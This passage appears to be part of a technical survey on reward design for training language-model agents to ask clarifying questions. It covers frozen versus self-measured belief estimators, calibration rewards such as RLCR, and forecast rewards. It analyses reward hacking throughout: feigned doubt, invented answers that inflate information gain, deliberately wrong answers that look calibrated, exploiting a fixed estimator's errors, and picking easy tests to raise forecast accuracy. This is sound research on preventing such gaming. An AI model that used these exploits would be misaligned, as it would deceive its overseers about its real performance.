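| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the policy thinks a query has probability $p$ of being ambiguous. Asking earns 0.6$p$ − 0.3 on average and staying silent earns −0.3$p$, so the bonus favours asking whenever $p$ is above 1/3. If correct silence earned +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be 1/2. Group-relative training partly undoes this asymmetry. All attempts in a group share the same query, so when only the bonus differs between them, dividing by the group's standard deviation penalises the two kinds of mistake equally and moves the threshold back to 1/2.

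The system also normalises the information gains separately, comparing each question with the others in its group. An average question, or the only question in a group, therefore gets an information advantage of zero. The gain ranks questions against each other, while the bonus supplies most of the incentive to ask one. The normalisation also cancels the 0.3 weight on the gain, unless other per-turn penalties enter the same calculation.

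### What freezing removes

If a policy that measures its own belief learns to treat a remark about window seats as proof that the user wants Monday morning, the measured gain from that remark goes up. A frozen reference model gives the same belief for the same conversation at update 300 as at update 1, so the part of the gradient that changes the measurement is exactly zero. The measurement also can't drift through shared weights, so a developer can compare information gains from different stages of training.

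Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, froze a belief estimator for the same reason in a different task. They train a model to mark students' exam answers and penalise it when the mark it is heading towards strays too far from the correct one. After each reasoning step, a frozen copy of the model gives a probability for every possible mark, from which the system computes an expected mark $\hat m_k$. With $m^*$ for the correct mark, $M$ for the maximum, $T$ for the number of steps and $\beta$ for the error they tolerate, the penalty is

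$$r_{\text{shape}} = -\frac{1}{M\,T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ |\hat m_k - m^*| - \beta\big)$$

Wu and colleagues point out that a policy measuring its own belief could reduce this penalty by changing the readout instead of marking more faithfully. They didn't test a self-measured version, but they compared the frozen copy's beliefs about the mark with those of a policy trained from the same starting point on outcomes alone. Across 200 test attempts, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.064, and the beliefs moved further apart later in the reasoning. Ordinary training therefore changes measured beliefs even when no reward depends on them, though the shift was small and nothing suggests that it was harmful in itself.

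Freezing the reference model only partly prevents feigned ignorance. The policy can no longer raise its gains by learning a lower starting belief, because the reference's starting belief is fixed. But the policy can still lower the measured belief by writing doubt into the conversation, because the policy's text is part of the reference's input.

### What freezing leaves

If a frozen reference model treats every yes as accurate, it will keep doing so, because it can't learn from failed bookings. Freezing the model also doesn't stop a simulated user from revealing too much in response to vague questions.

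Replies that contradict the user's intent also mislead the reference. If the user wants 2019 and the simulated user replies "2018", a sensible question lowers the reference's belief in the correct answer and loses reward. Li and colleagues repeated their training with smaller models playing the user. With a 7-billion-parameter simulator, F1 (word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) was 0.783, close to the 0.795 with GPT-4o. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, which often named the wrong period or expense, F1 fell to 0.677 and the policy asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. Some of that fall may come from the test itself, if the 3-billion-parameter simulator also answered the policy's questions there.

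Clipping losses at 0.5 nats still allows a small reward for belief collapse. Suppose two years are equally likely and an irrelevant reply raises the reference model's probability for one of them to 0.97. The average reward would be −1.08 nats under the full logarithmic score, but it is +0.08 with clipping. A good question about the year earns 0.69, so this would matter mainly when the policy can't find one. The policy would also have to find replies that mislead a fixed model, which is harder than gradually becoming overconfident itself.

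#### Questions that the policy answered itself

Li and colleagues' policy answered its own questions instead of waiting for the user, and it sometimes rephrased the query as a statement. In both cases, the simulated user had no clear request to respond to and revealed little.

Restating the query should earn close to nothing, since the reply barely changes the reference's belief. An invented answer is riskier because it can earn more than a plain question. Suppose the two years are equally likely and the policy writes "Which year do you mean? 2019." Both measurements include this text, so the reference's belief in 2019 rises to 0.9 before the user has replied. If the user then names the right year and the reference's belief in it rises to 1, the gain is 0.11 nats when the invented answer was right and 2.30 when it was wrong, which clipping reduces to 2.0. The average is 1.05 nats, about 50%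 more than a plain question earns.

This exploit is theoretical, and the observed failures probably earned little reward because the replies were uninformative. The exploit comes from keeping the policy's text in the baseline, so freezing the model that measures belief can't prevent it. A developer could prevent it by cutting off the policy's turn at the question mark.

### The frozen-reference ablation

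Li and colleagues tested the effect of freezing directly, by replacing the reference with the current policy and leaving everything else the same. The results on PACIFIC's 1,952 validation queries, alongside their other ablations, were:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | F1 | F1 when the policy asked | Ambiguous queries asked about | Clear queries asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
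| Current policy as estimator | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| No information reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |

The self-measured reward did worse than no information reward, and only slightly better than no reinforcement learning. This is the most direct published comparison of a frozen and a self-measured reward for clarifying questions, and the difference between the two is large.

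It doesn't show a policy successfully gaming its reward, though. A successful hack would push the reward up while accuracy stagnated or fell. The average training reward in the self-measured run rose only from 0.47 over the first 100 updates to 0.53 over the last 100, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen reference. Those averages combine the information gain with the outcome and the bonus, so they could hide a rise in the information gain. But the policy seems to have learned little from a poor signal.

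Drift doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Both runs begin with the same estimator, because the current policy and the frozen reference are identical until the first update. Yet the self-measured run was already 0.15 behind over the first 100 updates. It also asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries, compared with 76% under the same bonus without an information reward. The information gains average to zero across the questions in a group, so they shouldn't discourage asking overall.

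The self-measured policy also seems to have done worse on queries where it asked nothing. If 16% of the validation queries are ambiguous, the figures in the table imply an F1 of about 0.64 on the queries it answered directly, against 0.81 for the policy trained with the frozen reference. The gap is partly because it answered more ambiguous queries without asking. But even if every direct answer to an ambiguous query scored zero, its F1 on the clear queries it answered directly would be about 0.74, against 0.84 for the other policy. The policy trained with the frozen reference may have asked about more of the hard queries, which would have left it easier ones to answer directly. Otherwise, something went wrong in the self-measured run that had little to do with how it valued questions.

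Each result comes from a single run with one random seed, and other changes to the set-up also had large effects. When Li and colleagues changed the size of the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, with the reference still frozen, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.702 or 0.703, both below the 0.744 of the run with no information reward. The self-measured run's deficit of 0.188 is about twice as large as these drops, so it probably reflects a real disadvantage, but its size is uncertain. Repeating both runs with several seeds, and scoring the same conversations with both estimators, would show whether the measurements diverged.

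### The case for self-measurement

The main argument for self-measurement, from Auzina and colleagues, is that a question's value depends on what the agent asking it already knows. A frozen reference has only the policy's initial knowledge, so it can keep rewarding questions the policy no longer needs to ask.

An outdated reference can also give too little credit. In CIGAsk, the reference has to find the correct figure in the table once it is given the year. If it can't read the table, the reply "2019" hardly changes its belief, and a good question gets no reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model's F1 on these queries was only 0.581, so the estimator's scores were probably unreliable for many questions that the policy later learned to use.

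Deng and colleagues chose self-measurement for a similar reason, and their reward rose steadily without collapsing. The method also improved results with two other clarifier models, from 14.8% to 17.2% of tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 15.7% to 19.4% with Qwen3-4B.

However, their design weakens the argument for using the clarifier's own uncertainty. The clarifier asks questions on behalf of a separate agent that carries out the task, so the uncertainty that matters is that agent's. The trained clarifier raised the average success rate of all five agents they tried, which presumably differ in what they know. Questions that reduced the clarifier's uncertainty also helped the agents, as one would expect when the missing information is a gift card number that no model could know without asking.

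Results from the small Qwen3 models that followed DeepSeek-V3.2's games of Twenty Questions support the same conclusion. Their beliefs tracked DeepSeek's progress even though they hadn't chosen the questions. Self-measurement probably matters most when policies differ a lot in relevant knowledge, for example when one already has access to the user's calendar.

InfoPO is harder to separate from the policy because Kong and colleagues reward a reply's effect on the policy's own next action. A frozen copy of the policy could compute the probability of that action with and without the reply. But as the policy learns new ways to use replies, the copy may assign the policy's actions a low probability in both cases, and the difference would be a poor measure of whether the reply helped.

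#### Lagged references

A lagged reference is a compromise between a frozen model and the current policy. It follows the policy slowly, usually as a moving average of its weights:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With $m = 0.99$, the contribution of any one set of weights halves every 69 updates. Over many updates, the reference incorporates what the policy learns, but a sudden change in the policy has little immediate effect on the reward.

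In Delta-Belief-RL, training with a lagged reference worked less well than using the current policy and counting only increases in its belief. This is weak evidence against lagging, because the lagged variant also kept negative values, and the current-policy variant that kept them had the same trouble with large negative updates. A fair test would compare the two references under the same rule, either counting only increases or keeping negative values.

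A lagged copy also has to supply both beliefs in the calculation, the one before the question and the one after it. Suppose the current policy supplies the second belief instead. If training has raised the probability of the right flight from 0.4 in the lagged copy to 0.5 in the policy, a question that draws no information appears to gain 0.32 bits.

Another possible compromise is to keep the policy close to its starting point. Auzina and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the reference policy and saw no noticeable effect on success during training, which may mean that drift wasn't doing much harm. But such a penalty applies to the text the policy writes, and their system measures belief after adding the words "Is the secret", which the policy doesn't write at that point. The measured belief could therefore move further than the penalty reflects.

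#### Periodic refresh

A developer could also freeze the reference for, say, 100 updates and then replace it with a copy of the current policy. Between replacements, the policy can't raise its reward by becoming overconfident, because its current weights don't affect the measurement. Each new copy will still have any overconfidence the policy has developed for other reasons, such as outcome training that favours the most common intent. Before each replacement, the developer could check the new copy on conversations with known intents, and keep the old one if the new one's probabilities are less accurate.

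How often the frozen estimator needs replacing depends on how quickly it becomes outdated. In the marking experiment, Wu and colleagues found that the policy trained with the frozen estimator stayed close to it, with an average divergence of 0.026 after 500 updates. Replacing the estimator would therefore have changed little. A policy that learns a lot from its training tasks would need a new estimator sooner.

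A separate belief model that trains alongside the policy gives weaker protection than a frozen one. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to describe the agent's beliefs and how certain they are, alongside another that chooses actions. The belief model's reward includes the agent's eventual success and a language-model judge's assessment of whether its beliefs incorporate new observations. It gets no reward if its output has an invalid structure, a rule intended to prevent reward hacking. The policy's reward comes from the task environment, so making the belief model more certain does not increase it. If a developer rewarded the policy for changes in the belief model's beliefs, the two models could learn to raise the reward together.

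### Other external estimators

#### A different or stronger model

An estimator from another model family is less likely to share the policy's mistakes. A stronger estimator may also update its beliefs more accurately. Experiments by Zou and colleagues showed that better updating can reveal a question's value when a weak updater would hide it.

But a stronger estimator can also reward questions whose answers the policy can't use. Suppose the policy asks which flight the traveller wants, and the traveller replies "the one that gets me to the board meeting". An earlier message gave the meeting time as noon on Monday. A strong estimator infers Monday morning and credits the question with 2 bits, while the policy fails to link the two messages and still has to guess. Asking "Monday or Thursday?" would have earned only 1 bit but helped this policy more. The outcome reward has to correct for this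 mismatch.

An estimator's calibration matters as much as its strength. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) turns a language model into a judge that answers multiple-choice questions with probabilities, and calibrates those probabilities with about a hundred labelled examples. The judge then rewards another model's reasoning without a reference answer. It stayed calibrated as that model changed during training, and the gap between the judge's rewards and the truth remained stable. The trained model became as accurate as one trained on the answer key, except on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed at the start, where it improved less. These were reasoning problems, so the result may not carry over to hidden intents, but it suggests that an outside estimator can be calibrated with few labelled examples. For the flight agent, a developer could collect a hundred conversations with known intents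 and check how often the flights that the estimator rates at 0.9 are the right ones.

#### Explicit Bayesian updating

A developer can also calculate the belief by applying Bayes' rule to a list of possible intents, instead of using the model's overall impression of the conversation. For the flight agent, this requires the probability of each reply given each flight the user might want. A sentence from the policy such as "the user clearly wants Monday morning" doesn't enter the calculation.

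With free-form conversations, writing down the intents and reply probabilities by hand is impractical. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a language model to supply them:

1. The model proposes a varied batch of possible answers that fit the conversation so far.
2. For each one, it estimates how likely the user's earlier replies would have been if that answer were right. The system discards any candidate that makes a reply too unlikely.
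3. The remaining candidates get equal probability.
4. The model proposes questions and predicts the reply to each under every candidate. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

With $N$ candidates $\theta_n$ and a question $x$, the system estimates the mutual information between answer and reply as

$$\text{EIG}(x) \approx H\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(\cdot \mid \theta_n, x)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big[p(\cdot \mid \theta_n, x)\big]$$

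Choudhury and colleagues found that language models often proposed answers that contradicted earlier replies and became overconfident too early, and that both problems grew as the conversation went on. To see how much this mattered, they skipped the filtering and used the model's raw beliefs. Success rates in Twenty Questions with GPT-4o, in per cent, were:

| Set of secrets | Prompting alone | Raw beliefs | Filtered beliefs |
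|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45 | 25 | 93 |
| Celebrities | 45 | 52 | 86 |
| Things | 34 | 19 | 64 |

Filtered beliefs did better in all 18 combinations of six models and three sets. This is strong evidence that a model's raw beliefs can be a poor guide to which question to ask. The evidence applies only indirectly to self-measured rewards, because BED-LLM chooses questions during use and doesn't train the model.

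Using it as a training reward would raise two difficulties. The language model still supplies the reply probabilities, so training can change them if that model is the policy. A separate frozen model would have to supply them instead. Discarding candidates outright is also risky when users make mistakes. If the user is wrong one time in ten and the system discards every flight that contradicts a reply, two replies eliminate the true flight in 19% of conversations, leaving its log-probability undefined. A weighted update that allows for errors would still give the true flight a probability of 0.09 after one mistaken reply and one correct one.

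#### Ensembles

Several estimators are harder to mislead than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose a misleading phrase raises one model's belief in the right flight from 0.25 to 0.97 and leaves two others at 0.25. The gains are 1.96, 0 and 0 bits, so their average is 0.65 and their minimum is 0. A straightforward question about the day should gain close to 1 bit under all three models, so it scores higher than the misleading phrase whether the reward is the average or the minimum.

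Using the lowest of the three gains is safer against a single misled model, but a good question then gets no reward if any one of the three misinterprets the user's reply. Copies of the same model with slightly different training would be easy to combine, though they might all respond to the same misleading phrase. Combining a language model with an explicit Bayesian calculation would make the errors more varied.

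### Overfitting a fixed estimator

A policy can't change a frozen estimator, but it can learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the general problem that a model may learn to get high reward without doing the task. Freezing the estimator makes this easier in one respect, because wording that misleads it now will still mislead it after the policy's next update.

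Comparing many attempts tends to reward such mistakes. Suppose 16 wordings of a question are equally useful, and the estimator's error varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring wording looks, on average, 0.53 bits better than it is. Training makes that wording more likely, and the next group of attempts includes variations on it.

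The outside estimator that Hutson and colleagues built to evaluate questions has a weakness of this kind because it counts a repeated reply as new evidence. After each reply, it gives each relevant concept a score $r$ between −1 and 1. The system then multiplies the concept's weight by $e^r$ and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose "morning" and "evening" start at 0.5 each, and a reply supports morning with a score of 0.9. The belief in morning rises to 0.71. If the policy asks the same question twice more and gets the same reply, the belief rises to 0.86 and then 0.94, although the repetitions contain no new evidence.

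Hutson and colleagues didn't use this estimator in training, so no policy learned to exploit it. In their experiments, a one-standard-deviation rise in measured gain was associated with games that were 43% shorter. Higher gains were also strongly associated with shorter games in conversations between people. These results show that the estimator works on ordinary questions, but not how well it would work on questions that a policy had optimised against it.

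### Rescoring with an unseen estimator

To detect this kind of overfitting, a developer can save conversations from several stages of training and score them again with an estimator that played no part in it. Better questions should look better to both estimators. Questions that exploit one estimator's mistakes should look better only to that one. The numbers might look like this:

| | Gain, training estimator | Gain, unseen estimator | Correct bookings |
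|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 bits | 0.4 bits | 40% |
| After training, better questions | 1.2 bits | 1.0 bits | 65% |
| After training, overfitting | 1.2 bits | 0.4 bits | 40% |

The developer should compare changes in the estimates rather than their levels, because some estimators are more confident in general than others. Two reasonable estimators can also disagree about ordinary questions. Hutson and colleagues scored each question with both the language-model estimator and a database of everyday facts. Questions about where an object is found scored 0.19 standard deviations below average on the language-model measure and 0.08 above average on the database measure. The developer can ignore a disagreement of that size before training, but should treat one that keeps growing during training as a warning.

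For a self-measured reward, the developer can also rescore old conversations with the new weights. If those conversations show larger gains than they did with the old weights, some of the improvement comes from a change in the measurement.

No published study appears to have tested a question-asking policy this way. The nearest precedent is *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which used GPT-4 to identify responses that had exploited a reward model trained on human preferences. Those responses lay unusually far from ordinary ones in the reward model's internal representation. A developer could use a similar distance, which takes little compute to measure, to flag conversations during training and then run the unseen estimator only on those.

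Rescoring can't expose a policy that relies on an overly talkative simulated user, and estimators trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. If the developer uses the second estimator to decide which version of the policy to keep, its mistakes begin to shape the policy, so the next check needs a new estimator.

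## Rewarding stated beliefs for being accurate

A developer can also leave the belief inside the policy, ask the policy to state how confident it is, and reward it for stating its confidence accurately. The policy might book the Monday morning flight and write "confidence 0.25". The training system then checks whether the booking was right and scores the stated confidence.

The usual score is the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is

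$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The policy's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$, so honesty gives the best score on average. In the window-seat example, Monday morning has a 25% chance of being right. Claiming 97% gives an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.03² + 0.75 × 0.97² ≈ 0.71, while claiming the true 25% gives 0.19. The squared error never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic score has no limit.

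### Correctness minus squared error

The Brier score can't train a useful agent by itself. A policy that books a flight the user has already ruled out, and claims zero confidence in it, gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the squared error from a reward for being right:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its expected reward is

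$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

An honest policy therefore earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly zero, which is less than the average for any honest answer with some chance of being right. For example, an honest guess with a one-in-four chance earns 0.06 on average. Raising the confidence in that guess to 97% lowers the average to −0.46.

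Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. They also did not divide by the group's standard deviation, a step that can reward a collapse even under a proper score. They trained a second model on mathematics problems.

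Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy, similar tasks | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
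| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The model in the first row almost always stated a confidence above 0.9. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what a model gets if it is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where the RLCR-trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

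The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also confirmed that the correctness term is necessary. When they took a model trained for correctness and continued training it on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and stated confidence, not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% with a calibration error of 0.08.

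### Answering wrongly to look calibrated

Adding a correctness term to the reward doesn't always remove the incentive to fail on purpose. A policy can still earn more from a guaranteed failure, where calibration is easy, than from an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this problem confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

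Doubling the weight on the squared error in RLCR is enough to cause it. Honest confidence then earns

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 1/2. A policy with a one-in-four chance of booking correctly loses 0.125 on average by trying, and loses nothing by writing "Unknown" with zero confidence. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error at full weight, giving up is better whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Even after the user has named the day, an honest guess between the two remaining flights earns −0.19.

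In these schemes, the policy chooses the answer that its confidence refers to, so it can choose one that it predicts is wrong. The logarithmic score didn't have this flaw when applied to belief in the true intent, because the policy had no control over that intent.

Tan and colleagues work out which schemes are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A scheme resists hacking if it meets three conditions:

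1. $f'(c)/(c-1) = g'(c)/c$ at every confidence. This makes the expected reward level off at $c = p$, so that honesty can be the best choice.
2. This shared value is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

An honest policy's expected reward is $c f(c) + (1-c) g(c)$, and under the first condition its slope is $f(c) - g(c)$. Under the second condition, this difference never falls as $c$ rises. If it is at least 0 at $c = 0$, improving the chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. RLCR meets this requirement with a difference of exactly 0, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the squared error is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0, so the scheme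 fails the requirement.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with safe and unsafe schemes. Some of its accuracy scores, in per cent, were:

| Reward | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | Same, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Squared error doubled | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
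| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

On HotpotQA, doubling the squared error made the model lose about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern because giving up increases the expected reward only when the model is unlikely to be right. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe schemes led the model to give up almost completely.

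The hard BigMath problems don't fit so well. A model trained for correctness solves only 32% of them, below the threshold of one half, yet doubling the squared error made almost no difference. The 32% may be an average over problems the model is fairly sure about and problems it can't do. Damani and colleagues also saw no hacking with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, although the same reward made their model give up on nearly every case of a guessing game designed to be uncertain. A scheme that looks harmless on one dataset can therefore still ruin the policy on another.

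Giving the logarithmic score a smaller weight can prevent hacking. Tan and colleagues limited confidences to between about 0.005 and 0.995, and found no hacking when the logarithmic score had a weight of 0.19.

Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee good training. One safe scheme, with $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems. The conditions determine which policy would earn the most, but training may not find it.

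That scheme also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 0.5, a model loses 0.055 by claiming 0.7 and 0.032 by claiming 0.3. Reporting the true chance is still best, but a model that can't judge its chances perfectly does better to err on the low side. Across most of the models and datasets, schemes that penalised overconfidence more heavily produced less overconfident models. A developer might accept some loss of accuracy to reduce overconfidence in an agent that buys non-refundable tickets.

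### A separate model for beliefs

RLCR attaches one number to one answer, but an agent in the middle of a task has many beliefs. The belief model in *Agent-BRACE* writes them as a list of claims, such as "the key is probably in the living room", and updates the list after each observation. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The acting policy receives the goal, this list and the latest observation, but not the full history.

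The belief model's reward, which is zero if the list is malformed, is the average of four scores:

- **Tracking:** a language-model judge multiplies the share of new facts that the list includes by the share of claims that aren't out of date.
- **Correctness:** the judge compares each claim with the true state of the game. A true claim with a suitable label gets full credit, and a true claim with an unsuitable label gets half.
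- **Diversity:** this is the entropy of the labels, rescaled to run from 0 when every claim has the same label to 1 when the list uses all seven equally. It is meant to prevent collapse onto a single label.
- **Success:** the belief model gets credit, discounted by time step, if the agent completes the task.

The models trained on text-adventure quests and were also tested on treasure hunts and cooking games. With 3-billion-parameter models, the system completed 72.8% of games on average, compared with 58.3% for an agent trained to choose actions directly. With 4-billion-parameter models, it completed 79.3% against 74.0%, although it did worse on the cooking games (69.0% against 75.5%). The ablations gave these averages, in per cent:

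| Version | 3 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Two labels instead of seven | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| No tracking or correctness scores | – | 75.3 |
| Success score only | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief model not trained | 51.3 | 56.7 |

Freezing the belief model hurt performance the most. A frozen estimator can work well when it only calculates rewards, but this policy acts on what the belief model writes, so a poor list directly causes poor decisions.

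No experiment removed the diversity score alone. Removing the two judge-based scores lowered the larger model's result by 4 points, and also removing the diversity score and the format rule lowered it by another 14.5. The diversity score or the format rule may therefore matter a great deal, though all four components together added only 1.5 points for the smaller model.

#### Whether rewarding spread causes underconfidence

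The diversity score measures spread across labels, not across possible intents. If four flights are equally likely, an honest model labels each of them "possible" and gets a diversity score of zero, even though its belief is spread as evenly as possible across the flights. To score higher, the model has to call some flights more likely than others without evidence.

Once the agent knows a lot, the same score encourages false doubt. Suppose a list has ten true claims, all directly confirmed by the user. Labelling them honestly gives full marks for correctness and zero for diversity. If the agent relabels three of them "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", correctness falls from 1 to 0.85 and diversity rises from 0 to 0.48. Each score counts for a quarter of the total, so the agent gains 0.12 from diversity and loses 0.04 from correctness.

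The published measurements show underconfidence, but they exaggerate it by counting "unknown" as a probability of zero, although the model's instructions define it as having no evidence. The judge rated 68% of claims labelled "unknown" as true in early steps and 54% in later ones. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time.

The same treatment of "unknown" inflates the Brier score, which fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. The paper says the score stayed below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, but both figures are higher than that.

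The share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% during a game, so the diversity score didn't stop the model from becoming more certain as evidence arrived. Testing whether the score caused some of the underconfidence would require a run without it. *Agent-BRACE* treats underconfidence as the safer error because an underconfident agent keeps exploring. But when the agent explores by questioning a person, the extra questions take up that person's time.

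### Forecasts checked by execution

A belief model can learn to exploit the mistakes of the judge that scores it. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan et al., 2026) avoids using a judge by training coding agents to make forecasts that the computer can check. Before each action, the agent writes a short summary of the situation and predicts whether a test will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will run without an error. It then either states that it trusts the forecast or abstains.

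Training raises the probability the policy gives to what actually happened, which amounts to a logarithmic score on the forecast. A separate reward covers the decision to trust. On the software-repair tasks, trusting a correct forecast of a clean run earns 0.05, trusting a wrong forecast loses 0.0625, and abstaining loses 0.02. If the forecast is right with probability $q$, trusting earns

$$0.05q - 0.0625(1-q) = 0.1125q - 0.0625$$

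This is positive only when $q$ is above 56%. But because abstaining also carries a penalty, trusting is the better choice whenever $q$ is above 38%. The reward therefore encourages the policy to trust some forecasts that are more likely wrong than right. The decision also gives much less information than a stated probability, since it is the same when $q$ is 40% as when it is 99%.

A 32-billion-parameter agent trained this way fixed 57.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for an agent trained without forecasts. Without the reward for trust decisions and the step-by-step credit based on it, the agent fixed 54.2%. During training, the accuracy of its forecasts about test results rose from 44% to 69%.

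Better foresight may explain only part of that rise, because the policy chooses which tests to run. Suppose it predicts routine tests correctly 90% of the time and informative ones 50% of the time. If it runs equal numbers of each, its forecasts are 70% accurate. If it switches to four routine tests for every informative one, accuracy rises to 82%, even though it predicts neither kind better than before. Having the policy forecast the results of the same set of tests before and after training would separate the two effects.

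Ge and colleagues block one version of this shortcut. They give no trust reward for predicting that a test will have no readable result, because a policy can always cause that outcome, for example by obscuring the command.

### Applying accuracy rewards to questions

None of these experiments trained an agent to ask a user questions. The closest is RLCR's training on questions with missing paragraphs, where the model could express uncertainty but couldn't ask for the missing text.

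In principle, though, RLCR's reward encourages the flight agent to ask useful questions. An honest policy earns 0.06 on average if it books immediately, 0.25 if it first asks about the day, and 1 if it also asks about the time of day. Asking about window seats leaves the reward at 0.06. Feigning doubt at the start doesn't increase the reward, because only the confidence in the final booking counts.

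The same reward makes leading questions less attractive. In the earlier example, the belief in Monday morning is 0.7 and users falsely agree 60% of the time. An accurate policy earns 0.49 if it books straight away, 0.57 if it asks a leading question first, and 0.73 if it asks a neutral one. Under the entropy-drop reward, the leading question earned more than the neutral one.

This works only if the policy has learned how far to trust a yes. If simulated users never agree falsely, a policy that states full confidence after every yes will be accurate in training but overconfident with real people. RLCR's larger calibration errors on unfamiliar tasks suggest that training wouldn't automatically correct for this difference. Rewarding accurate beliefs also doesn't discourage the policy from asking vague questions when the simulated user is overly talkative.

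Calibrating a policy's stated confidence may not calibrate its token probabilities. When Damani and colleagues measured confidence from the answer's token probabilities in their correctness-trained model, the calibration error was 0.36, because the model had usually committed to an answer in its reasoning. A developer who trained stated confidence but still calculated information gain from token probabilities could leave the original exploit in place.

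Rewarding forecasts of the user's replies, as ANTE rewards forecasts of test results, could discourage useful questions. If the policy forecasts honestly, a yes-or-no question with an even chance of either reply has an expected squared error of 0.25. A question that will get a yes 97% of the time has an expected squared error of only 0.03, but it provides far less information. A policy rewarded only for accurate forecasts would learn to ask questions whose answers it could already predict.

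A policy that chooses which claims to write can take a similar shortcut by adding obvious ones. If two of its four claims are right, adding six obvious claims raises the share of correct claims from 50% to 80%. The instructions in *Agent-BRACE* limit this by requiring claims about the agent's location, exits, relevant objects, possessions and progress. For the flight agent, the training system could require a probability for each of the four flights after every reply and score all four against the true intent. This would stop the policy from choosing which of its beliefs are scored, though it would still choose which questions to ask.
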